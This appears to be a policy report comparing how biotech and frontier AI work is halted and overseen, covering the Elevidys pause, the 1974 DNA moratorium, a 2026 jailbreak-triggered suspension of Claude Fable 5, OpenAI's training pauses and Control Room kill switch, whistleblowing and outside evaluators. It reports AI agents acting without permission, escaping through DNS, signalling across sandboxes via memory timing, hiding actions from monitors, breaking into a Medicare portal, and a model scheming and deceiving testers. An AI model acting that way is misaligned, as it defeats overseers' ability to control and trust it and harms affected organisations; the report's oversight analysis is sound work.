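Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys boys' muscles. It uses an engineered virus to carry a shortened but working gene into muscle cells. Doctors cannot remove the virus after the infusion, so halting shipments protects only people who have not yet been treated.

In March 2025 Sarepta, which makes the therapy Elevidys, disclosed that a 16-year-old patient had died of acute liver failure. In June it announced a second such death, of a 15-year-old. Neither boy could walk. Sarepta stopped shipping Elevidys for patients who could not walk but continued for those who could. A 51-year-old man also died of liver failure in an early trial of a different Sarepta therapy that used the same type of virus. The company had told the FDA of his death but left it out of a major announcement to investors on 16 July, and the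 press reported it the next day.

On 18 July the FDA put several of Sarepta's trials on clinical hold. The hold could not stop sales of Elevidys, which was already approved. The FDA could have moved to suspend the therapy's licence on the grounds that it endangered health, but it first asked Sarepta to stop all shipments voluntarily. Sarepta refused that day, saying its data showed no new safety problem in patients who could walk.

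Sarepta had a point, since both boys who died after taking Elevidys were in the group it had already stopped supplying. But even if 700 patients take a drug and none dies, the true death rate could still be as high as about 1 in 230, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Waiting can also harm boys with Duchenne, because they lose muscle that no later treatment restores. How much it harmed them depended on how well Elevidys worked, and its main trial had missed its primary goal.

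Sarepta's refusal lasted three days. Its share price had fallen sharply, some hospitals had stopped giving the drug, and the company needed the FDA's goodwill for its other products. On 21 July it agreed to pause all US shipments from the end of the following day. On 28 July the FDA recommended that shipments resume for patients who could walk, and Sarepta resumed those shipments.

The FDA had meanwhile investigated the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil who had received Elevidys, and concluded that the therapy had not caused it. This mattered because a death among patients who could walk would have undermined Sarepta's main argument. But the drug itself had not changed during the six-day pause. Patients' families and politicians had also pressed the agency to relent, and Vinay Prasad, the official in charge of gene therapies, left the next day and returned within two weeks. Outsiders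 cannot tell how much the pressure mattered. In November the FDA limited the approval to patients who can walk, the same limit Sarepta had imposed on itself in June, and required its most prominent type of warning about liver damage.

### The moratorium of 1974

Each of these halts concerned a single institution or product. The usual model for a pause across a whole field is the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join genes from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Other research continued, though they urged caution over a wider group of experiments with animal DNA.

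The moratorium had no legal force, but scientists appear to have observed it. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace it with containment matched to the danger of each experiment. They still advised against the most dangerous experiments. NIH based its first guidelines on this approach in 1976.

The conditions for the moratorium were unusually favourable. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most of those laboratories depended on public money, and hardly anyone had a product to sell. AI companies considering a joint pause have customers and investors who can move to a competitor. But they could still copy the researchers who proposed the moratorium, who named the experiments to postpone and called for a meeting at which scientists would decide what should happen next.

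### The order against Claude Fable 5

Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 for every user after the US Commerce Department ordered it to cut off foreign nationals. It had released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. The order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and covered all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that Commerce had sent the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it could not immediately check every user's nationality. Its other models stayed available.

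Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government acted after learning that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic stood to gain from this result, but outsiders could repeat much of the test because most of those models were public. More than 100 cybersecurity experts asked the government to reverse the order, according to Stan's *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (2026).

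The order's scope didn't fit the problem well, because a jailbreak works equally well for American and foreign criminals. The letter also gave no details of the security concern, so Anthropic had to work out what the government wanted fixed. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls, the rules on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners. By contrast, when the FDA imposes a clinical hold, its rules require it to give the company written reasons and a defined way to respond.

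Within days, David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that he hoped Anthropic would fix the safety issue so that the government could lift the controls, InfoQ (2026) reported. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the jailbreak in more than 99 per cent of cases. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong.

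On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 no longer needed export licences, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

The new filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often. If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, the fix made the product slightly worse without making anyone much safer. Anthropic still said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a transparent process and technical standards.

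### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

Before the summer's larger pauses, OpenAI paused internal deployment of a model built for long tasks after it took unwanted actions without permission. OpenAI then rebuilt the safeguards. Staff turned the observed failures into tests, and found that a model that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in use. Such tests are a sensible way to decide whether to restart a model with known faults, but they may miss new ones.

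The pauses that followed the Hugging Face break-in covered much more:

| Date in 2026 | What stopped or restarted | What continued or stayed on hold |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | Frontier models stopped running in research wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | Staff soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code |
| By 18 August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs and tests continued, while the largest planned run stayed on hold |
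| 28 August | The largest run restarted | Some small experimental runs stayed on hold |
| 20 September | Training and internal use of the most capable models stopped | Customers kept access to OpenAI's products |
| 1 October | Training and internal use restarted without internet access | OpenAI continued to test its safeguards |

OpenAI gave more than one reason for the August pause. According to EdexLive, Sam Altman said that capabilities were advancing much faster and that OpenAI had committed to step in when they began to outpace safety work. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it had paused some training after the break-in to strengthen its systems. Both reasons can be true, but outsiders can recognise a break-in, whereas they have to rely on the company to say when capabilities have outpaced safety work.

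OpenAI removed vulnerable shared services, cut back standing permissions and redesigned its networks so that the failure of one barrier would not give an agent internet access. It moved safety research into the new environments first, which was useful because a halt that stops safety research also delays the work needed to end the halt.

The evidence for restarting the largest run was weaker. OpenAI said the new requirements were in place, but the test results it published mostly supported the release of Astra, while the run was training future versions that might behave differently. On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, a research model reached an outside chatbot through a configuration error. According to the Russian outlet The Insider, it got out through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and another model monitoring the run caught it. The August repairs had left a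 gap in the network controls.

OpenAI published more evidence for the October restart. After July, it had kept some connections for logging, authentication and performance data. Its testing agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reported that, in one experiment, agents in separate sandboxes exchanged information through tiny differences in processor memory timing, without any network connection or shared files. The agents also found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a compression tool many websites use.

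OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened the network and resumed training after 11 days. It said its tests had found no easy way for agents to get online without the monitors noticing, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This does not mean that no route existed, and the claim depends on the monitors working.

In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

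Anthropic's pauses that summer were narrower. They covered only its external cybersecurity evaluations and its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, so training in lower-risk environments could continue. This limited the disruption, but it also meant that how much work stopped depended on the company's own ranking of its environments by risk.

### Control Room

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. Each job first obtains an identification number, and any job that runs a model as an agent must also have an approved safety case. Whenever a job requests output from a model, it sends its number to the inference engine (the software that runs the model), which checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a person or an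 automated monitor has stopped the job, Control Room denies the request and the job gets no more output from the model.

ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains that the researcher's own code can keep running after a stop but gets no new output. OpenAI put the control in the inference engine because researchers constantly change their code, and a safeguard in thousands of different programs would be easy to break. However, if an agent has already started a program on another computer, cutting off the agent does not necessarily stop that program.

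A stop takes effect within 35 seconds of Control Room receiving the instruction. The delay occurs because the system temporarily stores permissions to cope with the volume of requests, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. Under OpenAI's August targets, raising and checking an alert could take an hour, so the 35 seconds would be about 1 per cent of the total time. Letting monitors order a stop themselves could save far more time than eliminating the delay, but it would also interrupt more harmless work.

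If Control Room itself fails, the engines reject all requests until it recovers, so an attacker cannot free a job by disabling the service. The Insider reported that this rule already applied to frontier research when OpenAI announced the system, and that the company planned to extend it to other research within days. Control Room also checks for models running outside the system. Products for customers have their own shutdown controls, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026).

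Control Room would have made it easier to stop the hacking test on 27 June, but the on-call staff who advised that it could continue would still have had to change their minds. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has not published independent test results, the number of jobs it has stopped or the number of false alarms. The number of false alarms would be especially useful, because staff who have seen many false alarms may hesitate to stop a job when the danger is real.

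### Who can end a halt

Companies in both fields often begin halts themselves. The larger difference is in who can end them:

| Halt | Who began it | Basis for restarting | Who allowed the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca's US vaccine trial, 2020 | AstraZeneca | Review of the volunteer's illness and other safety data | The FDA |
| All US shipments of Elevidys, 2025 | Sarepta, at the FDA's request | Investigation of a death in Brazil | Sarepta, on the FDA's recommendation |
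| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | The Commerce Department; Anthropic extended it to all users | A new filter and government tests | The Commerce Department |
| OpenAI's largest training run, August 2026 | OpenAI | New security and safety requirements | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026 | OpenAI | Repairs, red-teaming and no internet access | OpenAI |

A company can often stop work faster than a regulator and limit the stop more precisely. OpenAI knew which workloads used the vulnerable services, while an outside official might have had to halt everything. A company may also be more willing to pause if it controls the restart. If OpenAI had needed a government's permission to resume in October, it might have tried harder to avoid pausing in September.

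A company that controls the whole halt can set the test for restarting after it learns what the delay costs, and then judge for itself whether it has passed. AstraZeneca probably wanted its American trial to resume as soon as the British one did, but the FDA made it wait another six weeks. No outside body had a comparable role in OpenAI's restarts. OpenAI published its evidence for the October restart on 23 October, 22 days after the models had resumed training.

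## Staff warnings, incident reports and outside review

OpenAI did not need anyone else's agreement to resume training in October 2026. Outsiders can influence a decision like that only if they learn of a problem in time. They may learn of it from a worried employee, a legally required incident report, or reviewers the company has given access.

### An employee with a concern

Suppose a tester at Anthropic discovers that the company approved a model without a test its Responsible Scaling Policy required. Her manager may have skipped the test, so she may need another way to report it. In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic promised to let staff notify the Responsible Scaling Officer anonymously, to protect them from retaliation, and to send complaints about the officer to at least one director. Anthropic revised its detailed rules on such reports in February 2026 and published them in March.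 The revision added reporting channels and let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach, which helps someone who has seen one odd result and isn't ready to accuse anybody.

Anonymity is hard to keep in a small team. If only three people knew about a missing test, the officer can probably guess who reported it. He may also have a stake in the outcome. In November 2026 the officer was Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic could show whether staff trust the channel by publishing how many reports it receives and how many it upholds.

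Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has given some legal protection to AI company staff who work on severe risks. Large developers must offer these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, update anyone who files a report each month on the investigation, and pass reports to officers and directors at least quarterly. They may not retaliate against these employees for reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that her warning contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

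SB 53's whistleblower protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The law doesn't list journalists or outside safety researchers.

Other laws protect some workers who raise concerns. A laboratory worker whose employer punishes her for complaining about unsafe conditions can file a complaint with OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, but only within 30 days. Employees of listed companies are protected when they report suspected securities fraud. Since Anthropic's shares began trading, that could cover an employee who says the company misled investors about safety, but not one who reports a danger that the prospectus described accurately. In the EU, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

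Employment contracts can discourage staff from raising concerns even when the law would protect them. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report and said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

### McClain v. Pfizer

Becky McClain, a molecular biologist at a Pfizer laboratory in Groton, Connecticut, complained repeatedly about safety there. She believed that in 2003 a colleague's work on her bench had exposed her to an engineered lentivirus, a relative of the HIV-based vectors that many laboratories use. She later had bouts of temporary paralysis. By her account, Pfizer refused to give her details of the virus's genetic make-up, saying they were a trade secret.

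Pfizer dismissed an employee in 2005, saying she had refused to return to work after medical leave. OSHA rejected her complaint, so she sued. The judge threw out her claim that the company's misconduct had made her ill, so the jury never considered it. In April 2010 the jury found that Pfizer had retaliated against her for speaking about safety, and awarded her $1.37 million.

The verdict is good evidence that managers punished McClain for a safety complaint, but not that the virus caused her illness. It also depended partly on Connecticut law, which, unlike the law in most states, protects private employees who speak on matters of public concern. McClain waited about five years for the award. A court can still compensate an employee after that long, but by then the laboratory will have finished or abandoned the experiment she was worried about.

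### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Wang had helped lead OpenAI's programme on safety cases.

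A month earlier, the news site The Information had reported that a new technique made Astra more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began a leak inquiry. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, security staff suspected the three of passing model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some had set their messages to him on Signal, a private messaging app, to disappear. Greenblatt denied giving confidential information to reporters. He also had a legitimate reason to talk to OpenAI staff, since METR had hired him to help analyse the records of the break-in.

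Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Both sides have also spoken to the press.

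| Point in dispute | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Managers explained them only verbally, and the stated reasons were a pretext | The three broke clear policies on sensitive information, and raising concerns played no part |
| Contact with outsiders | It was part of their jobs, and they shared no company secrets | The breach of trust went beyond what the letter describes |
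| Signal messages | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice | Signal was not an approved channel, but its use was not the only reason |
| An executive's email that Wang opened | IT had not removed her old access; she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes | The access itself was not the problem |

Both accounts could be largely true. The researchers say OpenAI was still writing its rules for outside investigators during the investigation, so Korbak could have broken a confidentiality rule while doing what he thought his job required. OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that their mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI has not said publicly which information they mishandled.

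Companies usually keep such details private, sometimes for the employee's sake. But Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns. OpenAI also has records that could settle several points, such as Wang's requests to IT and the permission to speak to Greenblatt that Balesni says he had. In its statement, OpenAI refers only to its own investigation. The Safety and Security Committee could ask an independent reviewer to examine the records without making them public.

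Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). If he raised this with managers, SB 53 might protect him. The law would help him less if the case depended on his messages to METR or Greenblatt, because outside evaluators are not among the recipients it lists for protected disclosures.

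Staff may become more cautious whichever account is right. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups. The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations. Of the three, clear rules on outside contact would be the easiest to check, and they would protect the company's secrets as well as its staff. In 2024, OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outsiders.

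### Deadlines for reporting an incident

An employee can choose whether to speak up, but many companies must report certain incidents by a deadline. The deadline depends on what happened and which rules apply:

| Rules | What happened | Deadline | Who must hear of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Guidelines | An accident exposed someone at biosafety level 2, or may have exposed someone at level 3 or 4 | Immediately | The biosafety committee and NIH |
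| NIH Guidelines | Another significant accident, illness or violation | 30 days | NIH |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or for an imminent danger an authority such as the police |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The EU's AI Office |
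| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The EU's AI Office |
| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days | The EU's AI Office |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | The EU's AI Office |

The EU deadlines start when a developer learns that its model was involved. The first report can be short. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act itself requires makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour limit from January 2027.

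California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition includes harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries caused by stolen model weights or by loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in that injures nobody may not count. The state keeps individual reports confidential and will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

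The NIH deadlines are strict, but the people who would have to report an accident first decide whether it counts as one. In December 2019, a trainee at the University of Wisconsin–Madison was working with engineered bird flu viruses when the breathing hose came loose from their protective hood. The university concluded that the trainee had not been exposed and did not tell NIH for two months, although a detached air hose in that laboratory would seem to count as a "potential exposure".

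The best figures on under-reporting are old. Jesse Gelsinger's death prompted NIH to ask about serious adverse events in gene therapy trials. Researchers had promptly reported only about 6 per cent of them, and NIH received the other reports only because it asked. The figure covers patients in trials, so it can't be applied directly to laboratory accidents, and reporting may have improved since.

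Companies not covered by the NIH Guidelines do not have to report incidents to NIH. Employers must tell OSHA within 24 hours if an employee is hospitalised because of an accident at work, but a mild infection caught in a private laboratory may be recorded only in the company's own log. Canada closes much of this gap by requiring all licensed laboratories, public and private, to report exposures to dangerous pathogens, and it publishes annual counts. These counts can rise because laboratories are reporting more honestly, even if they are no more dangerous than before, so regulators should be careful about penalising the ones that report most.

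### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent's developer discovered this in August, at least a month later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days after the discovery.

Better monitoring would shorten the time before discovery, but the company chose to wait after that. It may have had reasons, since investigators have to work out what an agent did and a hasty report can be wrong. But until the portal's operators knew about the intrusion, they could not check their records for it or replace any exposed passwords. The EU code's short first report is a sensible solution, because the developer can send a warning before it has a full explanation. A signatory would have had at most five days to report if the portal had been European and the access had counted as a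 serious cybersecurity breach.

California's rules would probably not have helped, since nothing suggests that the access met the definition of a critical safety incident. Even if it had, the report would have gone to an emergency office in California. On 9 September, the day before the Australian government heard about the portal, OpenAI's head of global affairs published a proposal closer to what Australia needed (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). It would require developers to give an organisation prompt written notice when their models get past its security without permission and materially access its protected systems or confidential information. A law would have to define "prompt" as a number of days.

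### What outsiders can see and stop

An incident report tells outsiders what the company chose to write down. Inspectors and evaluators can look for what it left out, if they have access to the right records:

| Reviewer | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| FDA inspectors | Factories and the records behind a drug, but generally not finances or prices | Nothing on their own, but the FDA can halt a trial or refuse approval |
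| British workplace safety inspectors | Laboratories, staff and records | Any work that risks serious injury, immediately |
| The EU's AI Office | Documents it requests and models it evaluates | The European Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market |
| The UK's AI Security Institute | Models that companies agree to share | Nothing |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's own risk staff can see, with exceptions | Nothing, but it can publish its findings |

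METR's staff probably see more of Anthropic's daily work than an FDA inspector sees of a drug company's. An inspector may visit for a few days, but managers know that a bad finding could keep their product off the market, whereas METR has to rely on persuasion and publicity.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and that it must approve the company's choice of reviewer. Without that approval, the company could pick a lenient reviewer. The power to approve a reviewer doesn't let the trustees stop a launch if the review is bad.

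A company can also review its own compliance. In its 2024 review, Anthropic found four shortfalls, including tests it finished three days late, and judged the risk minimal in every case. Its remedies for three of them included loosening or clarifying the policy. The fourth was a lack of basic testing techniques, and Anthropic began tracking those gaps.

Some of those changes were reasonable, and admitting a three-day delay is more than most companies have done. But the review covered only lapses that the company already knew how to look for. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a later and more worrying case. Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its classifiers, the programs that filter dangerous exchanges, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. It then raised its estimate of the past risk from known chemical and biological weapons. An outsider who tested the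 filters every month might have found the gap sooner.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. The first report covered the danger that a model might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR (METR, 2025), along with internal documents and written answers to its questions, and METR interviewed key employees. The report and the review both changed several times during this process, and METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low.

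METR was less satisfied with Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of the risks from automated AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it expected Anthropic to update the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the argument relied heavily on evidence outsiders could not see, such as internal tests and a survey of how staff used the models.

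In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. Unlike Anthropic, however, it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on staff interviews and internal data covering about 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to AI, NDTV reported. On benchmarks, the company appeared to have made as much progress in one year as in the previous two. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is whether AI could compress two years of progress into one. The measures differ because the threshold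 uses progress from 2018 to 2024 as its baseline and METR did not attribute the whole speed-up to AI. But they are close enough that a company should have to explain why it thinks it is still below the threshold.

Readers cannot properly check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. His argument is serious, and also convenient for a company with commercial secrets to protect. A second reviewer with the same access could test METR's conclusions without publishing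 the evidence.

Redactions were less of a problem earlier in the year. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk from AI agents used inside the companies. The companies gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

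METR takes donations and does not accept payment from the companies for its reviews, although they give it access to models and computing credits. This makes it more independent than an auditor who needs the client's fee, but it still needs the companies to grant it access. Outside evaluators can also become a security risk. METR's *Updates* records two security incidents in 2026, including one in which attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes that no sensitive information was accessed in either incident.

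### Desks inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training and talk to the people building it, whereas a conventional reviewer may arrive after the company has decided to launch and has a finished report to defend.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) said that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a leading AI developer.

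Anthropic and OpenAI were slower to agree on publication. Reuters reported in October that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR, an outside evaluator, asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about any limits on access.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had begun work with access similar to an employee's. They had company computers, office space and most of the access that Anthropic's own risk teams have, but they could not see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or company practices, though it can demand narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without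 revealing the redacted material.

Anthropic planned three tiers of access for evaluators, and only METR had the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in this tier with a review of the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

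Excluding model architecture could leave out something important, because a new design can make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. The dismissed OpenAI researchers were worried about this. A blanket exclusion is understandable, since the design is also valuable to competitors. One trusted evaluator could perhaps inspect the design on a company computer and report only whether it weakens monitoring.

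Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports a comparison between the evaluators at Anthropic and bank examiners. American regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks, where they see much that the public never does. The banks cannot remove these examiners, and the examiners' agencies can order a bank to change its practices. Anthropic, by contrast, invited METR in and, as far as the public terms show, could later end the arrangement.

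OpenAI had made less visible progress by late October. On 9 October it said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks. On 22 October it reported on a pilot in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat its monitoring of internal agents. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. The company said it would announce continuing partnerships "imminently". A three-week test of one system is useful, but much narrower than the ongoing, employee-like access Altman had promised.

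### Audits that the law requires

Few laws require AI companies to accept outside review. The EU's code of practice normally requires signatories to use independent external evaluators for their most capable models. They can skip external evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early enough and found nobody suitable. The code has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since August 2026.

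California's SB 53 does not require independent audits. A large developer must state how far outside evaluators took part in its assessments, but it need not use any. According to Lehane, OpenAI endorsed four more California bills in September, when they were awaiting the governor's decision. Two of them concern outside review of AI companies in general. SB 813 would create a process for designating qualified independent assessors, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet independence standards.

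Illinois will require audits from 2028. OpenAI supported the state's bill, SB 315, and independent audits in a bill before the Massachusetts legislature. Until 2028, American companies will mostly rely on voluntary arrangements. The White House Accord that six companies signed in September 2026 includes external auditors but has no legal force. If leading models remain commercially important for only about six months, a company could release about two more generations before the Illinois requirement begins.

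A legal duty to allow outside audits would make it harder for a company to exclude an evaluator after a critical report. But the audits could be poor if lawmakers require them before enough people know how to do them. An auditor who can only confirm that a company followed its own policy will pass a company that follows a weak policy.

### Whether a review has changed a decision

Outside reviews have changed what companies write and how they test. Anthropic revised its risk reports while METR was reviewing them. When OpenAI was preparing to publish the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, METR and others recommended changes to its safety experiments. OpenAI still released the models, and METR later published an account of how the company had responded to the recommendations.

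Reviews have also led companies to fix faults. In 2025 the US government's AI testing centre found a way to take control of computers that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was using, and OpenAI fixed the weakness within one business day. In March 2026 a METR employee found new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents, and the October pilot later found new ones in OpenAI's monitoring. Such findings are easy to act on because the company also wants the fault fixed, and fixing it rarely delays a launch by much.

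The closest case to a blocked release is that of Claude Opus 4. In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, inside or outside the company, because it schemed and deceived testers too often. Anthropic had not yet decided to release that version, and it went on to release a later one. The company said it had seen similar problems in its own tests and had largely corrected them, so the model might have changed without Apollo's advice.

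No AI company is publicly known to have cancelled a finished model because an outside evaluator told it to. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of what its own staff found. It had released Astra with filters and monitoring, although the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model's tendency to launch attacks nobody asked for. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic withdrew the model only when the Commerce Department ordered it to act. In biotechnology, an FDA hold can stop a trial even if the company is confident in its own data.

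An evaluator's private influence would be hard to see, because it may persuade a company to delay before anyone announces a launch date, and both may keep quiet about it. On 30 November Anthropic postponed training its next model, 25 days after METR published its findings on the speed of the company's research. METR's work may have contributed to the decision, but the timing alone is not enough to establish that. The terms METR has negotiated would let it publish what it recommended and when, and Anthropic could then say which recommendations it had followed.
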